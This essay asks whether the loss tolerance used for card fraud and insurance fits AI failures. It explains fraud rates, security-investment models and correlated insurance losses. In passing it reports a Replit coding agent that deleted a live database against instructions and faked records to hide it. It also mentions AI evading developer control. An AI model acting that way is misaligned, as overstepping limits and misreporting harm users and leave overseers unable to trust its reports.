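# Whether insurance-style loss tolerance applies to catastrophic and irreversible AI risks

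## What is the case for tolerating AI failures as we tolerate fraud?

Loss tolerance means choosing not to prevent some losses because preventing them would cost more than the losses themselves. Banks, shops and insurers do this with fraud, theft and hacking. They accept a steady level of losses, repay most of the victims and keep operating. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer customers, write software and move money, and they also fail. Whether the same tolerance suits their failures depends a good deal on the kind of failure, because the harms people fear from AI range from a misquoted refund to human extinction.

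In an ordinary case of card fraud, a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a pair of shoes. *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, McKenzie's essay on payments, traces who bears the loss in the United States. The rules limit the cardholder's share to at most $50, and banks almost always waive that, so the cardholder ends up about where they began. The bank that issued the card then claims the money back through the shop's payment processor, and the shop treats the loss as a regular business expense, much like rent. Courts and lawyers are almost never involved.

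Suppose an AI developer loses control of a system that pursues unintended goals, and nobody stops it. Some experts warn that such a failure could, at the limit, lead to human extinction. Refunds would then be impossible because neither banks nor customers would exist. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues for a large AI insurance market, and its lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, but it grants that no institution can insure extinction.

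### The argument from analogy

The argument that would carry tolerance over from card theft to AI has four steps:

1. Cutting losses to zero would cost more than the losses do, so nobody can afford it.
2. Societies therefore accept a certain loss rate (losses divided by the value or number of transactions exposed to them, over a stated period) and repay the victims.
3. AI failures are losses too.
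4. So societies should set an acceptable rate of AI failure and insure against the failures that occur.

This argument is a reconstruction. Steps 1 and 2 follow McKenzie, who also applies them to benefits fraud and cheating on taxes but does not discuss AI.

The argument is persuasive for everyday AI. A merchant could eliminate fraud by never trusting anyone, but would lose most sales. Caution about AI has a similar drawback. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed AI projects for fear of errors and malfunctions. They gave something up by slowing down, though the survey doesn't show that they were wrong to do so.

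Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has made a rough attempt to estimate a loss rate for AI. It built one index of AI incidents from press reports, lawsuits and AI companies' own disclosures, and another of AI usage. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80 percent over the period. The company considers the data too noisy for strong conclusions. The index also doesn't weight incidents by severity, and Trout and colleagues think the worst single incidents are getting worse, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025.

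People who expect AI failures to be frequent and correctable may find driving a better precedent than card fraud, because society has tolerated deaths from driving. Americans kept driving throughout the twentieth century while deaths per mile fell by 90 percent. Insurers contributed to that fall by paying for crash ratings and lobbying for airbags. Fatal accidents were irreversible for the people they killed, but survivors, manufacturers and insurers could still learn from them.

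### How insurance turns losses into a price

Insurers describe a risk by its frequency (how often a loss happens) and its severity (how much each loss costs). Suppose 1,000 shops each use an AI agent, a system that plans and acts with little human oversight, to deal with customers. Each shop has a 1% chance per year of a blunder that costs $20,000. Its expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, or 0.01 × $20,000 = $200 a year.

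A shop loses either nothing or $20,000, and a small shop might not survive a $20,000 loss. Pooling many shops' risks in one fund makes the total paid out predictable. Each shop pays a yearly premium of perhaps $260: $200 for the expected loss and $60 for the insurer's costs, profit and capital. With 1,000 shops, the insurer collects $260,000 and expects ten claims, or $200,000. If the blunders are independent of one another, the number of claims will fall between 4 and 16 in most years. Sixteen claims would cost $320,000, and the insurer would have to cover the shortfall from its own capital. With 100,000 shops, the insurer expects 1,000 claims and will usually see between about 940 and 1,060, so the typical variation falls from 60 percent of the expected number to 6 percent.

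All of this depends on the losses being independent. Suppose instead that the 1,000 shops rent the same underlying model, and that each year there is a 1 percent chance of a defect that makes every agent blunder at once. Each shop's expected loss is still $200, but the fund now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $20 million in the other, against premiums of $260,000. Losses that tend to strike many policyholders at once because they share a cause are called correlated losses. This scenario is plausible, since three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, according to the figure that Trout and colleagues use.

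Insurance also changes how people behave. A shop that will get its $20,000 back has less reason to test its agent before deploying it to customers. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the usual remedies. An insurer can leave part of each loss with the customer (the first $5,000, say), charge careful customers less, monitor what they do, or refuse claims that arise from gross negligence. If these measures outweigh the moral hazard, insurance can make people more careful than they would be without it. Trout thinks this could happen among the leading AI developers, but only if governments intervene to shape the market.

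### Repayable, catastrophic and irreversible harm

The word "losses" in step 3 covers harms with very different aftermaths.

Ordinary repayable harm is a loss that someone can compensate without going bankrupt. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing, then faked some 4,000 records to hide the deletion. Fortune (2025) gives other examples that insurance could cover, such as a sales agent that exposes customers' personal details and a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. Even large losses can be repayable. A Minnesota solar company is suing Google over false statements in its AI search results, which allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts, an amount that a court can assess and Google can pay.

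A catastrophic loss is large enough to overwhelm those who would normally pay for it, whether or not society later recovers. Insurers use the term for losses starting at a few hundred million dollars. Trout and colleagues think that private markets could struggle to cover disasters in the low tens of billions, and they treat anything above about $50 billion as a "societal-scale" risk that private insurers can hardly cover. They estimate that American losses were some tens of billions of dollars from the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, roughly $150 billion from the attacks of September 11, 2001, and $20 trillion from the COVID-19 pandemic. These losses were catastrophic but recoverable, since the country's economy continued after each of them.

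Legislators have drawn their own line. California's SB 53, a law of 2025 whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most powerful models will materially contribute to one of two outcomes from a single incident: either more than 50 people are killed or seriously hurt, or property worth over $1 billion is damaged or lost. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

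- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes information already publicly available from other sources in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm that a model caused only in combination with other software and without contributing materially. Illinois adopted its own definition in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as virtually identical, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also reports that it matches California's measure.

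The legal category and the insurers' category only partly overlap. A billion dollars of damage is catastrophic under the California statute, but private insurers could easily cover it. Conversely, an accidental outage at a model provider might cost businesses tens of billions and fall outside the statute, because the model would have done none of the three things it lists. The California definition also sets a minimum level of harm but no maximum, so it would cover both a model that escaped control and killed 51 people and one that killed everybody.

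An irreversible loss is one that no later payment or effort can undo. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines the gravest kind, an existential catastrophe, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent lapse into some terrible form of society. Governments have often stepped in where private insurers could not, as they did for terrorism and nuclear power. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) points out that those risks were not existential.

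The boundary is less clear than these labels suggest. Every death is irreversible, yet insurers routinely pay wrongful-death claims. They can do so because the money goes to survivors in a society that continues. An existential catastrophe is different because it would leave no one to pay, to receive the money, or to try to do better next time.

### Equal expected loss, different risks

Expected loss is the natural measure for deciding how much fraud to tolerate, but it can be the same in very different situations. Suppose a payments network handles a billion transactions a year, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1,000 fraud. On average, there will be a million frauds a year, costing $1 billion. A technology with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a single disaster costing $1 trillion has the same expected annual loss.

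| | A million losses of $1,000 | One chance in 1,000 of losing $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Loss in a typical year | within a few million dollars of $1 billion | nothing |
| Standard deviation | about $1 million | about $32 billion |
| Loss in the worst case worth planning for | slightly over $1 billion | $1 trillion |

The payments network can add $1.01 to the price of each transaction, a cent more than the average loss, and be nearly certain of covering its losses every year. A fund for the trillion-dollar disaster that collected $1 billion a year would take a thousand years to fill, ignoring interest, and there is about a 63 percent chance that the disaster would strike before then. Capital requirements would not close the gap by themselves, because regulators typically require insurers to hold enough to survive the worst year in two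 hundred, and a one-in-a-thousand-year disaster is rarer than that. Trout and colleagues make the general point that, for the same expected loss, an insurer needs a much larger capital buffer when losses vary more.

We also learn much less from experience about a rare disaster than about fraud. One year of card records would be enough to estimate the fraud rate to within a fraction of a percent. But fifty years without a disaster would barely help us distinguish a tolerable risk from one ten times higher, because such a run is 95 percent likely if the annual chance of disaster is one in a thousand and still about 61 percent likely if it is one in a hundred.

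Even so, a trillion-dollar loss is financial, and the United States has lived through a larger one. If the single event were extinction, no one could pay for the loss, whatever dollar figure was assigned to its severity.

### What the four steps leave open

The claim that zero loss is unaffordable depends on comparing the cost of prevention with the cost of the losses prevented. A merchant can find both in its accounts. It is unclear how to make the comparison when the loss has no agreed price or its probability is a guess.

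Cardholders tolerate a payment system with some fraud largely because they get their money back. If the victims of an AI failure could not be repaid, who would be entitled to accept the loss rate on their behalf?

Treating AI failures like any other losses assumes that the failures are similar enough to one another for one method to handle them all. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect insurers to model self-driving car crashes fairly well because they are public and frequent. They expect much more trouble with chatbots and agents, whose errors often stay hidden, and they doubt that there will ever be a large set of incidents from which to price AI-assisted chemical or biological attacks. This leaves open whether insurers can learn anything about large AI failures from a record of small ones.

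Tolerating AI failures as we tolerate fraud would mean setting an acceptable rate of failure and insuring against the losses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no AI company that expressed its risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. xAI came closer than most, with a numerical threshold for misuse of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it did not set a tolerance for loss of control. It is unclear whether a society can choose an acceptable rate for something that may happen only once, or who could pay the claims.

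## Why do banks and firms accept steady losses from fraud and hacking?

Companies that handle payments routinely set acceptable rates of loss. McKenzie imagines a newly hired director of fraud who has to propose a target to the chief executive. A target of zero would be as silly as a marketing director's plan to spend nothing on marketing, because many measures that stop thieves also put off customers. Each extra box on a checkout form tends to lower the share of visitors who complete a purchase, so a shop that asks for a billing address as a security check will lose some sales. A shop that lets people buy without an account gets more sales but also more fraud, since it has no history by which to judge them. If a shop insisted on shaking every new customer's hand, it would keep out foreign fraud gangs but also most honest customers, because both are too far away to turn up.

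The optimal amount of fraud is above zero because each further reduction costs more as fraud falls. A shop's first precautions are usually cheap and stop a lot of theft, while later ones stop less and annoy more customers. The shop should keep adding precautions as long as the next one prevents more in losses than it costs in money and lost sales. Some fraud will normally still get through when the shop stops, and adding more precautions would make it poorer.

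### The merchant's rule

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single order, though McKenzie doesn't write it out as a formula. Suppose a merchant sells something at a price P, and its margin (the share of the price left after paying for the goods) is m. If the buyer is honest, the merchant earns mP. If the buyer is using a stolen card, the bank takes the payment back and the merchant loses what the goods cost, which is (1 − m)P. Call the probability of fraud q. The expected profit from accepting the order is then:

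(1 − q) × mP − q × (1 − m)P = (m − q)P

This is positive when q is less than m, so the merchant should accept an order if its probability of fraud is below the margin. The sums for a $100 order with a 20 percent chance of fraud are as follows.

| | Merchant with a 30% margin | Merchant with a 5% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if the buyer is honest | $30 | $5 |
| Loss if the buyer is a thief | $70 | $95 |
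| Expected result of accepting | $10 profit | $15 loss |
| Highest acceptable chance of fraud | 30% | 5% |

This fits the differences McKenzie describes between industries. Streaming services and video game companies often have margins above 90 percent, and they tolerate a lot of fraud to avoid losing a real customer. Sellers of Apple hardware or game consoles have thin margins and goods that thieves can easily resell. Some have staff review every new order, and hold a customer's first order until someone has spoken to the buyer.

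The rule sets the limit for the riskiest order worth accepting, and a merchant's overall fraud rate will usually be much lower. Suppose the merchant with the 30 percent margin receives 1,000 orders of $100. Of these, 990 have a 0.05 percent chance of being fraudulent and ten have a 20 percent chance. If the merchant accepts them all, it should expect about 2.5 frauds, or 0.25 percent of orders. Refusing the ten risky orders would cut the fraud rate to a fifth of that, 0.05 percent, but would also reduce the merchant's expected profit by $100.

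The rule leaves out several factors that would raise or lower the limit. Payment processors usually charge a merchant a fee for each disputed payment. With a $15 fee on a $20 order, the merchant with the 30 percent margin should refuse any order with more than a 17 percent chance of fraud. A merchant with more buyers than stock should be stricter still, because every console that goes to a thief could have gone to an honest customer at full price. But an honest first-time buyer may come back many times, which is a reason to take more risk on the first order.

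The rule also treats the probability of fraud as fixed, but thieves look for shops that are easy to defraud. A merchant that starts shipping risky orders may receive more of them.

The rule also leaves out two things that matter more for large risks. First, it counts only the merchant's money, although a fraud also takes up the cardholder's time, causes worry and puts goods in the hands of criminals. In his discussion of identity theft, McKenzie acknowledges that firms can spend "other people's risk budgets" to serve themselves, and he sees a role for regulation in such cases. Second, the rule treats one loss of $100,000 as no worse than a thousand losses of $100, although a shop with $50,000 in the bank might not survive the single large loss.

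### How much fraud is there?

Card issuers, merchants and their payment processors lost $33.41 billion to card fraud worldwide in 2024, according to the Nilson Report (2025), a card industry newsletter. People made $51.92 trillion in card purchases and cash withdrawals that year, according to the Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide* (2025), so the loss rate was about 6.4 cents per $100. The rate had been 6.6 cents in 2023, and the Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* predicted a further fall in 2025. The 2024 total still seems to be the latest, since the Washington Post used it as such in June 2026, in an article quoted in the Nilson Report's *Nilson in the news*.

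Payment providers in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) reported €4.2 billion of fraud in 2024, up 17 percent from 2023, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. That was about 0.002 percent of the value of all payments, or a fifth of a cent per €100.

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, puts total UK fraud losses in 2025 at £1.28 billion across 4.06 million cases. It doesn't give that total as a share of the value of payments. It does give a ratio of fraud to turnover for cards, which was 0.057 in 2025. The report states no unit, but the ratio is probably a percentage, which would mean British card fraud cost about 5.7 pence per £100 of turnover.

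| Payments | Year | Fraud | Divided by | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards worldwide (Nilson Report) | 2024 | $33.41 billion | $51.92 trillion in purchases and withdrawals | 0.064% |
| All payments, EEA (EBA and ECB) | 2024 | €4.2 billion | value of all payments | 0.002% |
| Cards issued in the EEA (EBA and ECB) | 2024 | €1.3 billion | value of payments with those cards | 0.033% |
| Credit transfers, EEA (EBA and ECB) | 2024 | €2.5 billion | value of credit transfers | 0.001% |
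| UK-issued cards (UK Finance) | 2025 | £595 million | card turnover | 0.057%, if the ratio is a percentage |

The loss rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Credit transfers, which are payments sent directly from one bank account to another, have about one thirtieth the loss rate of cards, yet thieves take nearly twice as much money through them. Their loss rate is low because companies use them to move very large sums. Transfers make up 92 percent of the value of cashless payments in the euro area but only 21 percent of the number, according to the ECB's *Payments statistics* (2026). A household would learn little about its own chance of falling for a scam from a rate that includes payments between corporations.

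More recent figures suggest the overall rate hasn't changed much. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026), which draws on the Central Bank of Cyprus, reports that fraud in the euro area came to €1.9 billion in the second half of 2025, up 8 percent on a year earlier. The ECB put cashless payments in the same six months at €117.8 trillion. If the two figures cover roughly the same payments, the loss rate was about 0.0016 percent.

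These rates of loss remain despite a great deal of prevention. British banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70 pence of every £1 that criminals tried to take without the account holder's permission. The number of card frauds rose from 1.8 million in 2016 to 3.8 million in 2025, but the total loss fell slightly. UK Finance credits security measures such as one-time passcodes with reducing the average loss, which fell from £410 per case in 2015 to £158 in 2025. Criminals still get around the passcodes by tricking people into reading them out.

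Banks don't willingly accept all the fraud that remains. UK Finance wants much less of it and is campaigning for new laws to reduce it. Some of the remaining loss exists because banks decided that further checks would cost too much, and some is fraud they would stop if they knew how. The loss rate alone doesn't show how much of the loss is of each kind.

### Europe's permitted fraud rates

European regulators have written tolerated loss rates into law. EU rules require strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, so customers must prove who they are in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. The extra step annoys customers, and merchants lose sales. The EU's 2018 technical standards therefore let a payment provider skip the check on an online card payment it judges to be low-risk, provided its fraud rate is low enough. The provider calculates this rate every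 quarter as the fraudulent share, by value, of all its online card payments. If the rate is above the permitted level for two quarters in a row, the provider has to stop using the exemption.

The permitted fraud rate depends on the size of the payment. Multiplying the rate by the largest payment in each band gives the expected fraud loss that the rules allow on that payment.

| Payments up to | Highest permitted fraud rate | Expected loss at the ceiling |
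|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 13 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 15 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 5 cents |

From the first band to the last, the payment ceiling rises fivefold, from €100 to €500, while the permitted fraud rate falls thirteenfold, from 0.13 percent to 0.01 percent. If regulators had only wanted to keep the expected loss at 13 cents per payment, they could have allowed a fraud rate of 0.026 percent at €500, but they set the limit at less than half that. Payments above €500 cannot qualify for this exemption at any fraud rate.

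So the rules become stricter as payments get larger, and by more than expected loss alone would justify. Regulators may have reasoned that a €500 theft does more than five times the harm of a €100 theft to someone living from month to month, or that larger payments attract more determined thieves. The expected losses in the last column are rough and probably too high for exempt payments, because the fraud rate covers all of a provider's online card payments, while the exemption applies only to those it considers low-risk.

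Strong authentication seems to reduce card fraud. The EBA and ECB found that fraud rates on card payments were about seventeen times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, than on domestic payments. Cross-border payments may be riskier for other reasons too, so authentication may not explain the whole difference. Among credit transfers, however, authenticated payments had higher fraud rates than unauthenticated ones, probably because banks run the check on the payments that worry them most.

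The EU is replacing the law behind these standards with a new Payment Services Regulation. In July 2026 the Bulgarian news site Investor.bg reported, in *Платежните измами в Европа надхвърлят 4,2 млрд. евро през последната година*, that officials expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. Providers would then have 21 months to prepare. On that timetable, the new law would apply from some time in 2028, and the permitted rates in the table should stay in force until then.

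### Who pays for the fraud?

Who bears fraud losses can differ between countries, even when their loss rates are the same. In Britain, it depends mainly on who made the payment. Criminals took £703 million in 2025 through unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment, and banks refund victims of card fraud in almost all cases. Criminals took another £576 million by tricking victims into sending the money themselves, and those victims got back £354 million, or 61 percent.

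The share of losses that victims recover varies with the type of scam. People who paid for goods that never arrived recovered 78 percent of their losses, and victims of romance scams recovered 67 percent. Victims of investment scams, who lost the most money overall, recovered only 48 percent.

Customers elsewhere in Europe bear more of the losses. Across the EEA, users of payment services bore about 85 percent of the €2.2 billion lost to fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, or nearly €1.9 billion (EBA 2025). The EBA attributes their large share mainly to scams that tricked people into making the payments themselves. Users bore a smaller share of card losses, 38 percent, though this varied by country from 12 percent to over 87 percent. In Cyprus, where the average fraudulent transfer was €6,300, users have historically borne around 95 percent of the losses on transfers, according to Cyprus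 Mail.

The idea that people tolerate fraud because someone repays them fits card theft in Britain, but these figures suggest it fits bank transfers in Europe less well. Europeans keep sending money this way even though most of them would get little back after a scam. They may consider the risk too small to worry about, have no practical alternative, or wrongly believe that the bank would refund them. A payment system can evidently survive without compensating most of its victims, as long as the losses are rare and fall on a few people at a time, but its survival does not show that the victims have agreed to that arrangement.

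How much fraud a bank prevents also depends on its share of the losses. Imagine a check that costs a bank €30 for every €100 of fraud it stops. A bank that bears 15 percent of the losses saves only €15 and has no financial reason to introduce the check, while a bank that must refund 88 percent saves €88 and has good reason to. Society gains from the check in both cases, since it avoids €100 of theft for €30. So a bank can correctly calculate the amount of fraud that is optimal for itself and still tolerate far more than is optimal for society.

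### Did compulsory refunds reduce fraud in Britain?

In October 2024 Britain's Payment Systems Regulator made banks refund most victims of scams. The rules cover payments of up to £85,000 between UK accounts, if the sender is an individual, a very small business or a charity and claims within 13 months. Banks refunded 88 percent of the losses covered by the rules in the first year. The 61 percent figure is lower because it also includes larger payments, international payments and payments by bigger companies.

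Supporters of compulsory refunds hope they will also prevent fraud, because banks that have to pay will try harder to stop scams. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection tools, write in their foreword to UK Finance's report that compulsory refunds are "fundamentally reshaping incentives". In its own foreword, UK Finance says that reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud". Refunds also create a risk of moral hazard among customers.

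The totals appear to support UK Finance. Scam losses rose by 19 percent in 2025, the first full calendar year of the new rules, and cases rose by 7 percent. The share of money returned to victims rose from 56 to 61 percent, but because losses grew, the amount victims did not get back also rose slightly, from £212 million to £222 million.

Yet comparing one year with the next can't show what would have happened without the rules. BioCatch's data from nine British financial institutions show 62 percent more scam attempts in 2025 than in 2024. Many of the investment and romance scams in the 2025 figures also began earlier, because victims can take years to realise they have been scammed.

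Losses also moved in different directions depending on the type of scam. They fell to record or near-record lows in scams that divert a payment meant for someone genuine, such as a solicitor or a supplier. Banks have good tools against these scams, including a check that the name on the account matches the intended recipient. That check is little use when the victim means to pay the criminal, believing in the investment or the romance, and losses from those scams rose by 35 percent, to £437 million.

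So the evidence doesn't show whether refunds prevented any fraud. Both sides also have an interest in the answer. UK Finance represents the banks that pay the refunds and wants technology and telecoms companies, on whose services most scams begin, to contribute. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin stand to gain if banks buy more fraud detection.

### How much should a firm spend on security?

A firm protecting its data from hackers faces a choice like the merchant's, but it must decide on a budget instead of an order. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out a now-standard way to work out that budget.

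Their model has four main quantities:

- L is the potential loss, meaning the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one. If an attempt is certain, L is simply the cost of the breach.
- v is the vulnerability, the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security.
- z is the amount of extra money that the firm spends.
- S(z) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after the firm has spent z.

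Without extra spending, the expected loss is vL. Spending z reduces it to S(z) × L, so the net benefit of the spending is:

[v − S(z)] × L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security reduces the expected loss, but by less than the dollar before it. The firm should then keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar.

To get a figure out of this, one has to assume how quickly spending reduces the risk. One of the simplest assumptions is S(z) = v/(1 + az), where a measures how effective each dollar is. The next dollar then reduces the expected loss by avL/(1 + az)². Setting this equal to 1 gives the best level of spending:

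z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

If avL is less than 1, the formula gives a negative number and the firm should spend nothing.

If x = avL, the best budget as a share of the expected loss, vL, is (√x − 1)/x. This share peaks at 25 percent when x is 4, so on this assumption a firm should never spend more than a quarter of its expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb also allow for security spending that works faster, by raising the bottom of the fraction to a power: S(z) = v/(1 + az)^β, where β is at least 1. The highest share of the expected loss worth spending is then (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 25 percent when β is 1, about 30 percent when β is 2 and about 35 percent when β is 10. As β grows, the share approaches but never reaches 1/e, or about 36.8 percent. The rule that a firm should spend at most 37 percent of its expected loss on security comes from this limit, though the best budget is often far lower.

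They found the same ceiling for a second family of formulas, in which highly vulnerable data are very expensive to protect. In one example, with a potential loss of $400,000, the firm should spend nothing extra if the vulnerability is below about 10 percent, because the data are already fairly safe, or above about 70 percent, because protection would cost more than it saved. A firm that followed this advice would knowingly leave some of its most exposed data without extra protection.

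The 37 percent ceiling depends on the choice of formula. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a case that meets all of the original assumptions but has a best budget close to 50 percent of the expected loss. After relaxing one technical condition, he found cases where it comes close to 100 percent. His examples are based on threats that a firm can remove completely for a fixed sum. If each dollar reduces the risk nearly as much as the one before, it makes sense for the firm to keep spending until the threat is gone. Willemson also sees no reason to think that either of Gordon and Loeb's families of formulas describes a real security problem.

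Counterfeit card fraud in Britain may be an exception to the claim that eliminating losses always costs too much. It has been falling since 2008, which UK Finance attributes to the chips that replaced magnetic stripes. By 2025 it was £4.7 million, less than 1 percent of card fraud. It persists mainly because criminals can use copied cards in countries that haven't adopted the chips. One design change nearly ended this type of fraud, and no one had to settle on an acceptable rate of it. A firm needs to know whether a single change could nearly end a threat or whether each extra dollar would only reduce it a little, and it can't use the model to find out.

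### What happens when the loss is a thousand times larger?

Suppose a breach would cost a firm $10 million, an attempt is certain, and the attempt has a 40 percent chance of success. If S(z) = v/(1 + az) with a = 0.00001, the first $100,000 of spending halves the risk. Then avL is 40, its square root is about 6.32, and the best budget is (6.32 − 1)/0.00001, or about $532,000. At that budget, the chance of a breach falls from 40 percent to 6.3 percent.

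Doubling the budget would reduce the chance of a breach to 3.4 percent and the expected loss by a further $289,000, but it would cost another $532,000. The model's smaller budget is sensible for a large company. If the company faced the same situation every year, it would suffer a breach about once every sixteen years and pay for it out of profits.

Now suppose the breach would cost $10 billion and nothing else changes.

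| | $10 million breach | $10 billion breach |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with no extra spending | $4 million | $4 billion |
| Best budget | $532,000 | $19.9 million |
| Budget as a share of expected loss | 13% | 0.5% |
| Remaining chance of a breach | 6.3% | 0.2% |
| Remaining expected loss | $632,000 | $20 million |

The loss is a thousand times larger, but the best budget is only about 37 times larger, because it grows roughly with the square root of the loss. The firm would accept a 0.2 percent chance of a $10 billion loss that might destroy it. If it made the same choice every year for fifty years, it would have a 9.5 percent chance of at least one such breach.

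Doubling the budget again would cut the risk to 0.1 percent. This would cost $19.9 million and reduce the expected loss by only about $10 million, so it would be a waste by the model's arithmetic. But the owners of a firm that couldn't survive the breach might pay that much to halve the chance of losing everything. The calculation can't reflect this because it treats a chance of destruction the same as a series of small thefts with the same expected loss.

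The result also depends on whose losses the firm counts. If $9 billion of the $10 billion loss would fall on customers and other outsiders, a firm that considered only its own $1 billion would spend about $6.2 million and leave a 0.63 percent chance of a breach. That is three times the risk it would accept if it had to bear the whole loss. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their model does not address this problem. It also omits attackers who change tactics in response to new defences, and single investments that protect several sets of data with correlated risks.

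In any case, a firm would struggle to estimate the inputs accurately. Gordon and Loeb say there is no simple way to find the probability of an attack or the vulnerability of the data, and that estimating a huge loss is also problematic. As with any rare disaster, years without a breach would do little to correct a wrong estimate.

In their 2002 paper, Gordon and Loeb assume that the loss is below some very large number, and they expressly exclude national or public assets and "other circumstances where a loss could be catastrophic". They do so because their model describes a risk-neutral firm, which cares only about the average outcome and is therefore indifferent between a certain loss of $20 million and a 0.2 percent chance of losing $10 billion. They consider this reasonable for most security problems but unrealistic for a catastrophe, where people would rather pay the expected loss for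 certain than take the gamble. A risk-averse firm should spend more than the model recommends, but Gordon and Loeb do not try to work out how much more, which depends on how strongly the firm wants to avoid the risk.

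## When can insurance absorb a loss?

A firm that follows Gordon and Loeb's model still faces some chance of a breach, and insurance lets it pool that risk with other firms. Pooling depends on the firms' losses being independent, and even a slight correlation makes a large difference.

### When does pooling stop working?

Suppose an insurer sells n policies, and each has a probability p of leading to a claim in a given year. The expected number of claims is np. If a policy counts as 1 when it leads to a claim and 0 when it doesn't, its variance (the average squared distance from its expected value) is p(1 − p).

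To find the variance for the whole pool, add up the n individual variances, then add a covariance for each ordered pair of policies. There are n(n − 1) of these pairs. Let r be the correlation between any two policies, where 0 means that the claims are unrelated and 1 means that the two firms always claim together. Each covariance is then rp(1 − p), and the total is:

variance = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)rp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

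An insurer covering 10,000 firms, each with a 1 percent annual chance of losing $1 million, has expected claims of $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, r is 0 and the variance is 99, so the standard deviation is about ten claims, or $10 million. The insurer can then expect to pay between $80 million and $120 million in about 19 years out of 20.

If r is 0.01, the expression in square brackets rises from 1 to about 101, and the standard deviation becomes about $100 million, as large as the expected claims. A correlation of 0.01 means that when one firm suffers a loss, the chance that any other given firm does too rises only from 1 percent to about 2 percent. But 10,000 firms form almost 50 million pairs, so the small effects add up.

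| Policies | Expected claims | Standard deviation as a share of expected claims, r = 0 | The same, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 140% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 31% | 104% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 99.5% |

If losses are independent, the insurer can make its results as predictable as it likes by selling more policies, but if they are correlated, the relative variation never falls below √(r(1 − p)/p), which is 99.5 percent here. Most of the reduction in variance comes from the first 1/r policies, or 100 in this example. After that, most of the remaining variance comes from factors that all policyholders share, including new ones.

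Very different dangers can produce the same correlation. Suppose attackers are unusually active one year in ten, and each firm's chance of a loss is 4 percent in those years and 0.67 percent in the others. Or suppose a flaw in software that all the firms use causes losses at about a third of them one year in a thousand, and each firm's chance of a loss is just under 1 percent in other years. In both cases, expected claims are $100 million a year, the correlation is about 0.01 and the standard deviation is about $100 million. But a bad year costs the insurer about $400 million in the first case and about $3.3 billion in the second.

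### How does an insurer survive a bad year?

An insurer pays claims out of its reserves, the money it has set aside for them. Under the European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), known as Solvency II, reserves must equal the probability-weighted average of future payments, adjusted for interest, plus a margin for risk. Such reserves cover slightly more than an average year's claims.

For worse years, the insurer needs capital, which is money its owners can lose. *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, a page from the EU's insurance regulator, EIOPA, states that an insurer must hold enough capital to cover its unexpected losses over the next year with 99.5 percent confidence. This is the 1-in-200-year standard mentioned earlier, and it applies to all "quantifiable" risks.

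Applied to the 10,000 firms, this standard gives a strange result.

| | Independent losses | A bad year once in ten years | A disaster once in a thousand years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | $10 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | $127 million | $430 million | $124 million |

The insurer that faces the thousand-year disaster needs slightly less capital than the insurer with independent losses. The disaster is too rare to affect the 1-in-200-year loss, and losses in years without it are slightly lower than average. If the disaster happened, the insurer would owe about $3.3 billion and have about $124 million. Regulators know about this kind of gap, and several also ask insurers to test their finances against specific disasters.

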